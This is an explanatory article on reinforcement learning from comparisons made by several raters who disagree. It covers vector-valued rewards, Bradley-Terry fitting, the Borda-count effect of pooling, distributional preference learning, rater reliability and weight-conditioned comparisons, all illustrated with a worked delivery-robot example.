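# Learning vector-valued rewards from several raters who disagree, for multi-objective reinforcement learning

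## What does it mean to learn a vector reward from several people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and somebody has to decide how to calculate it. This is easy for chess but hard for a delivery robot that should be quick, safe and cheap to run, and a mistake in the formula can train the robot to be good at the wrong thing. One alternative to writing the formula by hand is to show people pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, ask which clip is better, and fit a reward to their answers.

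Developers commonly put these questions to many people, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that those people may disagree. A *vector reward* has several numbers per step instead of the usual one. It can represent different people's wishes separately, or the different things they care about, so that somebody can openly weigh them against each other.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, or *state*. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run of a policy, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory. The *return* is the total reward along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. Most environments are partly random, so researchers judge a policy by its expected return, called its *value*.

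Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by one of four routes, each of which is a policy. Each route earns a total for each of two *objectives*, speed and safety. Two *raters*, the people who compare the clips, weigh those totals differently. Rater 1 is in a hurry and gives speed a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, while Rater 2 gives speed 0.2 and safety 0.8. A rater's *utility* for a route is the sum of its two totals, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that objective.

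| Route | Speed, safety | Utility for rater 1 | Utility for rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 0, 10 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Rater 1 ranks the routes A, C, D, B and rater 2 ranks them B, C, D, A. They agree on one of the six possible pairs, C over D.

### From comparisons to a reward

Raters say only which of two clips they prefer, so a learning algorithm has to infer the reward from their answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the version that later papers treat as standard. Three processes run at once in this system. The agent acts and produces trajectories. A person compares pairs of segments from those trajectories, shown as video clips one to two seconds long. A neural network, the *reward model*, is trained to fit all the answers so far, and the agent trains on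 the reward it currently predicts.

The link between rewards and answers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Write R̂(σ) for the sum of the predicted rewards over a segment σ. The model assumes that a rater prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ² with probability

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp R̂(σ¹) / [exp R̂(σ¹) + exp R̂(σ²)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp R̂(σ¹) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), the logistic function of the difference Δ = R̂(σ¹) − R̂(σ²). If the raters watch whole routes and answer according to the utilities in the table, rater 1 picks A over C with probability 0.88, since the difference is 2, and A over B with probability above 0.99, since the difference is 6. Rater 2 picks A over C with probability about 0.02. Under this model, raters are inconsistent when two routes have similar utilities, but almost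 never pick the worse route when the difference is large. People make mistakes even in obvious cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a tenth of the answers were random.

Training the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded answers as likely as possible, or, what comes to the same thing, to minimise the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = −Σ [ μ log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + (1 − μ) log P(σ² ≻ σ¹) ]

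The sum runs over all the compared pairs. The label μ is 1 if the rater chose the first segment, 0 if the rater chose the second, and ½ if the rater called them equally good. If the model gives "A over C" a probability of 0.88 and the rater chooses A, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the rater chooses C, the pair adds 2.13, and the next update pushes the predicted rewards of A and C closer together.

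The formula uses only differences in reward, so comparisons can identify only relative rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey mostly about language models. Adding 100 to the utility of all four routes leaves every probability unchanged. A learned reward of 8 is therefore meaningful only when compared with other learned rewards.

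With only 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, they used 5,500 human comparisons and the results were more mixed. Their formal set-up assumes that the reward should fit one person's preferences, but contractors made most of the comparisons, and more than one could work on the same run. On the games, training with human comparisons worked as well as or slightly worse than training with comparisons generated from the true score. They listed inconsistency between contractors among the possible reasons, which treats disagreement between raters as a kind of noise.

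### Rewards with several components

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning started from a different problem, the use of a single number as the reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how an engineer would usually handle a reservoir that should generate power and irrigate fields without flooding anyone. The engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for power and a penalty for dry fields, trains the agent, looks at the result, changes the numbers and trains again. In each round, the engineer guesses at a trade-off that the government, or whoever else is responsible for the reservoir, should decide. The engineer also can't fully predict the effect of the numbers, because doubling the reward for power need not double the power.

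The alternative is to leave the reward as a vector r(s, a) with d components, one for each objective. Returns and values are then vectors too, and two vectors cannot always be ranked. Route A is better than route C on speed but worse on safety, so arithmetic alone cannot determine which is better overall. Other pairs are easy to compare because one policy *Pareto-dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good on every component and strictly better on at least one. C dominates D in this way. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so those three make up the *Pareto front*.

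To go further, somebody has to turn each vector into a single number, which is called *scalarisation*. The usual choice is a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1. Applying the weights at every step gives the same result as applying them to the final total, so any ordinary learning algorithm will work. Most non-linear formulas lack this property. Suppose speed has weight p and safety has weight 1 − p. Route A then scores 10p, B scores 10(1 − p), and C scores 6 whatever p is. A wins when p is above 0.6, B wins when p is below 0.4, and C wins in between. A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies, each best under some weighted sum, that contains a winner for every choice of weights. Here it consists of A, B and C, the same three routes as the Pareto front.

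That agreement is partly luck. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mining company with three sites, two of which yield one mineral each while the third yields some of both. If the mixed site is poor enough, it never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. The owner may still want it, for instance because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. Route C would be in this position if it scored (4.5, 4.5). No route would dominate it, but under any weights either A or B would score at least 5.

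Tossing a coin between A and B gives (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4.5, 4.5) on both objectives. Hayes and colleagues point out that if the agent may randomise between policies, a convex coverage set is enough, even for non-linear utilities that rise with every objective. They add that the agent often should not randomise, since patients, for example, would probably object if a machine chose their medicine at random. A good average also does little for someone who cares how a single delivery turns out.

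### What a component stands for

So far, each component of the reward vector has represented an objective. In papers on learning from several people, a component may also represent a person, and writers switch between the two meanings without saying so.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a system that learns from several raters who disagree, uses separate symbols for objectives and raters. The number of objectives, which are a property of the environment, is d, and the number of raters is m. In the paper's example, the reward has d = 3 objectives (forward velocity, jump height, energy cost) and m = 2 raters with different preferences over them, so the agent's learned reward has two components. The paper's wording is looser than its notation, since it calls the per-rater models "objective-specific". *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*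 (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lists LEMUR among the methods that collect feedback on each objective separately, although under LEMUR's formal definition every rater judges a mixture of all the objectives. The confusion is understandable, because in two of LEMUR's test environments one rater likes fast movement and the other likes a slow gait that saves energy, which makes it hard to distinguish the raters from the objectives.

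For route A, the vector by objective is (10, 0) and the vector by rater is (8, 2). The choice between them affects how a third rater is added. If the components are objectives and the third rater's weights are known, those weights apply directly to the existing vector, so no new reward model is needed. If the components are raters, the third rater normally has to supply comparisons and gets a new component.

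The Pareto front can change too. Suppose a fifth route scores (11, −5), which makes it slightly faster than A and much more dangerous. It is on the front when routes are compared by objectives, because no other route is as fast. But the raters score it 7.8 and −1.8, and they score A 8 and 2, so A dominates it under their scores because both raters, including the one in a hurry, prefer A.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) find a use for both readings in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the method as a tool for serving people with diverse values. A designer can give each value, such as personal freedom or environmental impact, its own component, or give each stakeholder a component that represents their overall judgment. They also sketch a combination in which the reward has one component per value, each stakeholder has a personal utility function over those values,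 and another function combines the stakeholders' utilities to reach a decision. In 2024 they knew of no agent that did all of this.

### Two sets of weights

Separating raters from objectives also means separating two similar-looking kinds of weight. The *rater profile* ω holds the weights that one rater gives to the objectives. In the example, ω₁ = (0.8, 0.2) and ω₂ = (0.2, 0.8). The profile describes a person and is often hidden. Rater j's utility for a step is uⱼ = ωⱼ · r. The *policy weight* w is a setting that determines how a policy in training trades off the components of the vector reward, whatever those components are. In LEMUR the components are raters, so w determines how much each rater counts, and the algorithm chooses values of w across the whole range without using the raters' answers.

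Suppose the components are the two raters and w = (0.7, 0.3). Route A scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 and narrowly beats C at 6. Someone who mistook these for weights on speed and safety would work out 7 for A and think the contest much less close. The weights that the policy really places on speed and safety are a blend of the two profiles:

0.7 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.3 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.62, 0.38)

For any w, the weight on speed stays between 0.2 and 0.8, because a blend of profiles cannot be more extreme than the profiles in it. The reckless fifth route beats A only when the weight on speed is above 0.83, so no policy weight over these two raters can make it the best route.

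If the components are objectives instead, ω and w have the same form, and a rater's ideal policy is the best one at w = ω. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) uses this to recommend the convex coverage set as a starting point for finding compromises, because the set contains each person's favourite policy, whatever their weights, as long as everyone's utility is a weighted sum.

### Two lines of research, and when to settle a conflict

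*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that work on learning from comparisons assumed a single true reward, which people's preferences reflect with some noise. Multi-objective reinforcement learning allowed several rewards but, as Adikari and colleagues observe, usually assumed that someone had already specified them all. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017), an early attempt to combine the two approaches, already mentions that each objective can be interpreted as the payoff of a different agent. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an explicit vector-valued reward model on comparisons but, according to Adikari and colleagues, assumes that they all come from one rater. Drago and colleagues let the rater answer that two options are incomparable because each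 is better in a different respect. Christiano and colleagues had also offered people a "cannot compare" button, but discarded those answers.

When raters disagree, someone has to decide whose preferences give way, and the methods differ most in when that happens. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) does it before learning any reward, by merging the raters' labels into one crowd label for each pair and training a single reward on the result. Pooling all the raters' answers in one dataset also settles the conflict at this stage, but by a rule nobody chose. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, 2024) describes both an early and a late version. The early version combines the feedback itself, while the late one learns a reward for each person and then combines the rewards using a rule from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. LEMUR leaves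 the conflict unresolved and outputs a set of policies for the people concerned to choose from.

If the labels for the four routes are merged, the raters split one against one on five of the six pairs, and a tie-breaking rule must decide those pairs. If each rater has a separate reward, a plain average selects C, with 6 points against 5 each for A and B, while a rule that counts rater 1 more than twice as heavily as rater 2 selects A. If the conflict is left open, a city planner receives A, B and C and can see what each rater would give up under each route. The planner still has only one robot to send and must disappoint someone. But Roijers and colleagues, who had committees and legislatures in mind as well as single users, argue that people find it much easier to choose between actual alternatives than to put weights on hypothetical ones.

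## What is lost when disagreeing raters are pooled into one reward?

The default is to train one reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons, because the standard loss doesn't use the rater's identity. Leaving out route D for now, suppose that 60% of the answers about routes A, B and C come from people like rater 1, who rank them A, C, B, and 40% come from people like rater 2, who rank them B, C, A. If nobody makes mistakes, A beats C, A beats B, and C beats B, each in 60% of comparisons.

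The rewards that best fit these answers under the Bradley-Terry model are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B, so an agent trained on them takes route A. But C has the highest mean utility across the group, at 6, compared with 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 for A and 4.4 for B. Switching from C to A raises utility by 2 points for each person in the majority and lowers it by 4 for each person in the minority, but the comparisons don't include the size of either change. The fitted rewards are also close together. A gap of 0.27 would describe a single person who can hardly choose between A and C, whereas everyone in this group has a firm preference.

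### What a pooled reward measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's answer but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, the criterion the rater had in mind, a detail that the rater could see but the model could not, and a passing lapse of judgement. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled answers that depend on hidden context ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins, on average, against the others. In the example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 40%.

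The proof rests on one equation. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each option's reward is zero. Leaving out a small regularisation term, this gives for every option a

Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

Both sums run over the other options c, û is the learned reward, σ is the logistic function, and p(a, c) is the share of answers that favour a over c. The left side is the model's predicted number of wins for a, and the right side is the actual number. Predicted wins always increase with reward, so the option with more actual wins must have the higher reward.

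The theorem assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of options, and a reward model that can give each option any value. In control tasks, however, the clips come from whatever the agent is doing at the time, and the reward for a clip must be the sum of the rewards for its steps. The Borda count is therefore an idealised description of what a real system learns.

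It also depends on which options are in the comparisons. Here are the win rates with and without route D:

| Route | Win rate among A, B, C | Win rate with D added | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 5.6 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.4 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.67 | 6.0 |
| D | – | 0.33 | 4.0 |

Adding D, which is nobody's favourite, puts C in first place because C beats D every time and A beats D only 60% of the time. The pooled ranking now happens to match the ranking by mean utility. In robot training, a period of clumsy behaviour that produces many bad clips is equivalent to adding D.

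Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count in a way that makes the loss easier to see. It replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile among all that person's options, then averages the percentiles. Someone whom an option would badly harm therefore counts the same as someone who mildly dislikes it, if both rank it equally low. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The others need the information badly, but pooled comparisons train the chatbot to provide less of it. They don't claim that strong feelings should always get their full weight, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

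A better algorithm can't fix this using the same answers. Suppose that people like rater 1 valued route C at 3 instead of 6. They would still rank the routes A, C, B and answer every question as before, but C's mean utility would fall to 4.2, leaving A with the highest mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this more generally. For any deterministic algorithm that learns only from such comparisons, there is some population whose mean utilities it ranks wrongly, even with unlimited data. Inconsistent answers help a little, because people choose less consistently between options they value similarly. If everyone in the original example errs as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, A's win rate falls to 57% and C's rises to 55%, but A still wins.

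Pooling can also reward raters for lying, a familiar weakness of Borda elections. If the minority pretended to prefer C to B, C would win 70% of its comparisons and the agent would take C, which the minority likes much better than A.

### Learning a spread of utilities for each option

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, *distributional preference learning*, keeps the pooled answers but changes what the reward model outputs. For each option it gives a probability distribution over utilities instead of a single number. In one version the output is a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a beats b is

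P(a ≻ b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of utility values, so it can represent a group split into two camps. Training again makes the recorded answers as likely as possible. For the delivery routes, the ideal result would be that A is worth 8 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, while C is worth 6 for certain. Collecting more answers need not shrink the spread, because it represents hidden context and not a shortage of data.

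The spread can be used to measure how much hidden context matters in a dataset. The measure, called r² as in ordinary regression, is the variance of the mean utilities across options divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within options. A value of 1 means that hidden context has no effect. For routes A, B and C the true value is 0.07, because people disagree about A and B far more than the three means differ.

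Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot responses. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of these comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons, but 0.53 on the two combined. This drop showed that the combined data mixed different criteria, even though the model's input did not include which criterion applied to each comparison.

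They then made the reward more cautious by scoring each response at the first percentile of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary pooled reward scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. The grid version did so 13% of the time with cautious scoring, though its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the ordinary reward's. Without cautious scoring it did so 32% of the time, so the distribution was useful only together with a rule for acting on it. A reward trained only on the harmlessness answers made this error 4% of the time, but it was no better than guessing at which response was more helpful.

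Cautious scoring would also select route C, whose worst case is 6, compared with 2 for A and B. But the formula treats the utilities of two options as independent draws, so it can represent disagreement about A and about B, but not the fact that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. A planner who wants to know what each rater would give up has to keep the raters' answers separate.

### The case for treating disagreement as error

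Raters sometimes give wrong answers because they are tired, misread the question or click the wrong button. Averaging over many raters is a good way to remove these errors, whereas learning a separate reward for each rater preserves them and leaves less data for each reward.

Rater-reliability models improve on plain averaging by giving careless raters less influence. In the usual form, which Liu and colleagues describe, all raters share one reward r, and each rater has a reliability parameter β:

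P(a ≻ b) = σ( β (r(a) − r(b)) )

With β = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and with β = 0 the rater chooses at random. When two routes differ by 2, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of picking the better one from 88% to 73%. Liu and colleagues consider a single β per rater restrictive, because a rater can be reliable on one kind of question and poor on another. Some newer models let β vary with the type of question or the rater's background.

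The shared reward causes a more serious problem. Suppose r follows the majority, so that it equals rater 1's utilities. Rater 2 then disagrees with r on five of the six pairs of routes, and the best-fitting β for rater 2 is negative. The formula cannot represent a careful person with different priorities, so it describes rater 2 as someone who tends to pick the worse route. If the designer rules out negative values, β becomes zero and rater 2's answers have no effect on the learned reward.

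Xue, An and colleagues developed a different way of coping with unreliable answers in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023). Their concern is that contradictory answers make the learned reward fluctuate during training until the agent fails to learn. The first part of their method is a bottleneck in the reward model. An encoder network turns each state and action into a Gaussian distribution over a *latent space*, a set of internal variables, and a decoder turns a sample from that distribution into a reward. The loss becomes

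L = φ · KL( p(z | s, a) ‖ N(0, I) ) + cross-entropy loss

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed standard Gaussian. The weight φ is normally small in similar models, but Xue and colleagues set it at 100. The larger weight narrows the range of predicted rewards and reduces how far a few contradictory answers can shift them.

The second part is an *ensemble*, several reward models trained side by side. An encoder that has learned nothing about an input tends to return the standard Gaussian, so Xue and colleagues treat a large divergence from that Gaussian as a sign of confidence. For each state and action, they weight each model's predicted reward in proportion to the exponential of that model's divergence.

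The experiments used six simulated tasks, three on locomotion (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped) and three on manipulating objects with a robot arm (Button Press, Hammer and Sweep Into). A hundred scripted raters answered the comparisons. PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm for learning from comparisons, scored about 1,000 on Walker with a perfect rater and roughly half that with the hundred imperfect ones. Adding the new method brought it almost back to the perfect-rater level on Walker, Button Press and Hammer, and close to it on Cheetah. On Quadruped, PEBBLE alone never learned to walk properly, but with the new method it was near-optimal. The gain on Sweep Into was smaller. The strong constraint mattered a lot. On Cheetah, the score was around 200 with φ = 1, around 400 with φ = 10 and nearly 600 with φ = 100.

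These are good results on unreliable raters, but "diverse" in the title is misleading. Every scripted rater computed its answers from the same true reward, so none preferred a different gait. The raters differed only in how random and short-sighted they were, how often they made mistakes, and how readily they called two segments equal. Xue and colleagues say their work is separate from research on capturing different intentions in a crowd, and their experiments give no reason to expect the method to serve rater 2.

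In his bachelor's thesis, *The Human Factor*, Páez Franco (2024) tested training without any such protection. He reversed a fixed share of scripted answers in three simulated control tasks and trained on the pooled result. Reversing 25% significantly hurt performance on the two harder tasks, a lunar lander and a walking robot. On the easiest task, swinging up a pendulum, the agent withstood 25% but not 40% when the algorithm chose the most informative questions. With a quarter of the answers reversed at random, the better segment still wins most comparisons, so unlimited data would give the same Borda ranking. The losses are therefore probably due to the limited number of answers. He also averaged each result over only three runs.

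### Telling an error from a difference in values

Páez Franco describes the reversed answers as conflicting feedback from different people, but they could equally be mistakes. If nobody recorded who gave which answer, a dataset in which everyone errs 40% of the time looks the same as one in which 40% of people want the opposite. Researchers who know who gave each answer can look for patterns, and some methods search for groups of raters even without that information. But researchers usually need to ask raters for something beyond a single answer to each question to separate error from values with any confidence.

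Researchers can ask raters the same question twice to see how consistent they are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. Among the pairs where they had first called one response only slightly better, they did so in 17 out of 29. Two different people with the same tendencies would also agree about 68% of the time, so raters could disagree on a third of comparisons without differing in values. Páez Franco cites agreement of about 73% among OpenAI's raters and 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. Those were different tasks and ten participants is a tiny sample, but the numbers give reason to doubt that every disagreement is a clash of values.

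In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters are consistent before deciding how to combine their answers. They want to separate real preferences from answers given without an opinion, opinions formed on the spot, and answers that depend on how the question was asked. A real preference should stay the same when the question is repeated, reworded without changing its meaning, or shown with its options in a different order. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but not that the verdicts improved. Some raters may waver because a case is hard, and removing them leaves the decision to people who find it easy.

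Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that consistent raters can disagree because they interpret the same word differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test and still disagree with one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Better instructions might remove that disagreement, and giving each rater a personal reward would be the wrong solution.

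Explanations can expose such differences. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters decided whether one sentence follows from the other in each of 500 pairs, and explained each label in a sentence. Two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the same raters judged the pooled labels and explanations blind. If a rater rejects their own explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If the other raters accept an explanation for a label they hadn't chosen, both labels are probably defensible. Writing and judging explanations takes far more work than clicking on the better of two clips, and preferences are a harder case than sentences with a fairly definite logical relation.

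*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a simpler check on social-media posts, in which raters had labelled each post as hateful or merely offensive and highlighted the words that justified their label. Most pairs of raters who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words, and some had highlighted identical ones. They had evidently read the post and used different thresholds for calling it hateful, so inattention is a poor explanation, though they may have understood the two labels differently. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how raters read and found that longer and looping reading paths went with more disagreement. Such a path could reflect either low confidence or careful reading by someone with an unusual opinion, and the path alone is not enough to tell which.

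The format of the question can also create disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three chatbot responses as acceptable or not and give a written reason, rather than pick a winner. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of judgements. In one case, they accepted both pragmatic advice about a workplace dispute over Gaza and a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations. If the delivery raters accepted any route worth at least 6 to them, they would all accept C, which ranked second in the pooled comparisons of A, B and C.

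The paper's main figure deserves less weight. For 79% of its 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two of the three people who judged them, and Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that several valid views coexist. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The written reasons are better evidence that the extra responses had real support, but the paper gives only a few illustrative examples.

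Whether a disagreement counts as error also depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Under *extension*, raters try to answer as the designers would. Under *evidence*, they help establish a fact about the world or about what the public thinks. Under *authority*, a representative group of raters is entitled to decide how the system should behave, even if the designers disagree.

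When raters stand in for the designers, their disagreement is noise, and the designers may correct it. Coyne's example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and leaned against hiring raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Disagreement about a fact, such as whether a robot touched the kerb, is also noise, and a majority vote will often settle it. But if the question is what the public thinks, the split among raters is the answer. And if the raters have authority, low agreement doesn't mean they did poor work, and the designers need a moral argument for whatever decision rule they use. Coyne warns against mixing these roles carelessly. A company that selects raters for agreeing with its staff and then presents the result as the public's decision shifts responsibility onto people who never had the power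 to decide.

Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each one. This suits the delivery robot well, because a single comparison between two routes mixes two questions. The safety of a route can be a question of fact, so it makes sense to pool several opinions on it, but the people who live with the robot should decide how to weigh safety against speed.

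### When pooling is good enough

Pooling is usually the right choice if raters want the same thing and differ only in how carefully they answer. Reliability weights or the method of Xue and colleagues can then make it work with less data. Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters must also understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. They think many tasks with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions.

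Pooling can work even when raters have some real differences in taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues write each person's utility for an option as the group's mean plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, then under a mild technical condition the pooled reward ranks the options by mean utility. The delivery routes violate the same-distribution assumption, because the deviations for route A are +2.4 for the majority and −3.6 for the minority, while those for route C are zero for everyone. Options at the extremes of a trade-off will often violate it too, because they divide people more than a compromise does.

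Pooling is also safe for any pair on which everyone agrees. Both raters prefer C to D, so C has the higher win rate in every mixture of the two groups. A developer could use a pooled reward to rule out D, then choose among A, B and C with a method that keeps the raters' preferences separate.

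## How can comparisons train a reward with several components?

A comparison gives the learner a single answer, but a vector reward for the delivery robot needs one number for speed and another for safety. What the learner can infer about each number depends on the question. A developer can ask which of two routes is better overall, better on one named objective, or better under a stated trade-off, such as a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on safety.

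Route A is 4 points ahead of C on speed and 6 points behind on safety. If the two raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, they pick A with these probabilities:

| Question about A and C | Rater 1 picks A | Rater 2 picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Which is faster? | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Which is safer? | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Which is better if speed and safety count equally? | 0.27 | 0.27 |

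The raters disagree only about which route is better overall, because only that question depends on their own priorities. The other questions keep differences in values out of the learned reward, but their answers don't show what each rater wants, so the developer has to find that out separately.

### What each question demands and reveals

The overall question is the easiest to set up because the rater can react to a clip as a whole, without a list of objectives or any numbers. But the rater weighs the objectives privately, so the learner receives the result of only one weighted sum. For example, Rater 1's probability of 0.88 corresponds to a utility gap of 2, which could come from 4 points more speed and 6 points less safety, or from 2.5 points more speed and no difference in safety.

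If raters answer a separate question about each named objective, the developer can train one reward per objective using the ordinary loss. Developers of language models have done this for years, as in the Anthropic comparisons mentioned earlier. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method that Drago and colleagues cite, collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to pick a lock, its response can lose on helpfulness and win on harmlessness without any contradiction in the data. Other projects divide feedback more finely, for example by category of error.

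Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, say that people find it easier to compare two items on one objective at a time than to give a global preference. Their example is comparing two papers on novelty, clarity and correctness. This is plausible, since the rater doesn't have to weigh clarity against novelty. However, raters must answer one question per objective for every pair, and their answers give no information about an objective that the developer forgot to list.

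Separate questions also leave the components' scales unconnected. Suppose near misses are hard to spot on video, so raters answer the safety question as inconsistently as they would if every safety gap were half its true size. The learned safety scores for A, B and C are then 0, 5 and 3 instead of 0, 10 and 6. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, A now scores 5 and C scores 4.5, so the robot takes A, although C has the higher true total. Each route still scores highest under some weights, so the agent can still find all three. But a planner who chooses equal weights gets a different trade-off from the one they asked for.

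Asking raters to compare options under stated weights connects the objectives' scales, because the rater has to weigh a gain in speed against a loss in safety. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that the weights supply the information that comparisons alone can't reveal, but object that the rater must be able to put numbers on the objectives before combining them. A weight of 0.8 on speed means little until someone has decided how many points to add for a saved minute and subtract for a near miss. A rater who follows the instructions perfectly but imagines safety on a scale half as long as the designer's will prefer A to C at equal weights. The rater must also answer according to priorities that may be very different from their own.

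### Learning from answers under stated weights

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia built a system, Pb-MORL, around the trade-off question. Each data item is a tuple (σ¹, σ², w, μ) of two segments, the weights stated in the question, and the answer. The label μ works as before, except that ½ also covers cases the rater finds ambiguous. Pb-MORL uses the same kind of weights, one per objective, in its questions and in policy training, so w is the policy weight from earlier.

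The reward model is a neural network that predicts a vector r̂(s, a) for each state and action. Write R̂(σ) for the discounted sum of these vectors over a segment. The weight-conditioned Bradley-Terry model is

P(σ¹ ≻ σ² | w) = exp(w · R̂(σ¹)) / [exp(w · R̂(σ¹)) + exp(w · R̂(σ²))]

The loss is the same cross-entropy as for a single reward. Only the formula that turns the two predicted vectors into numbers for comparison uses the weights w. The network doesn't receive w as an input, so the same vectors have to fit the answers under every w.

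Suppose the learner doesn't yet know how A and C differ, and call the unknown gaps x for speed and y for safety. Under weights of (0.8, 0.2), the rater picks A with probability 0.88, which corresponds to a weighted gap of 2. Under (0.5, 0.5) the probability is 0.27, which corresponds to a weighted gap of −1. This gives two equations:

0.8x + 0.2y = 2

0.5x + 0.5y = −1

The only solution is x = 4 and y = −6, the true gaps. Repeating the question under the weights (0.8, 0.2) could never have determined both gaps. Adikari and colleagues make the general point that a label constrains only one weighted sum, so if all the questions about d objectives use the same weights, d − 1 directions remain unconstrained.

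Training the network by gradient descent has an effect similar to solving equations. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap on objective i is wᵢ(P − μ), so each answer moves the components in proportion to their weights. Suppose a model initially predicts no difference between A and C, which makes P equal to 0.5. Before scaling by the learning rate, an answer of "A" under (0.8, 0.2) changes the predicted gaps by (+0.4, +0.1), and an answer of "C" under (0.5, 0.5) changes them by (−0.25, −0.25). Together they give (+0.15, −0.15). The model now predicts that A is faster and C is safer, although neither answer was about speed or safety alone.

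A rater who never makes mistakes gives the learner less information, because there are no probabilities to measure. This rater picks A whenever the weight on speed is above 0.6 and C whenever it is below. The learner can locate this threshold by asking for comparisons under several weights. The threshold determines the ratio of the two gaps, 6 to 4, but not their sizes. That ratio is enough to choose between these two routes under any weights.

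### The training loop

The agent's policy takes the weights w as an input, so one network covers every trade-off. The agent starts with random actions, then acts under various weights. It stores each step, along with the reward vector the reward model predicts for it, in a *replay buffer*, a memory of past experience. At regular intervals, the system draws 300 pairs of segments and 10 sets of weights and asks the rater to compare the segments in each pair under every set. It adds the 3,000 answers to the earlier ones and updates the reward model on random samples from the whole collection.

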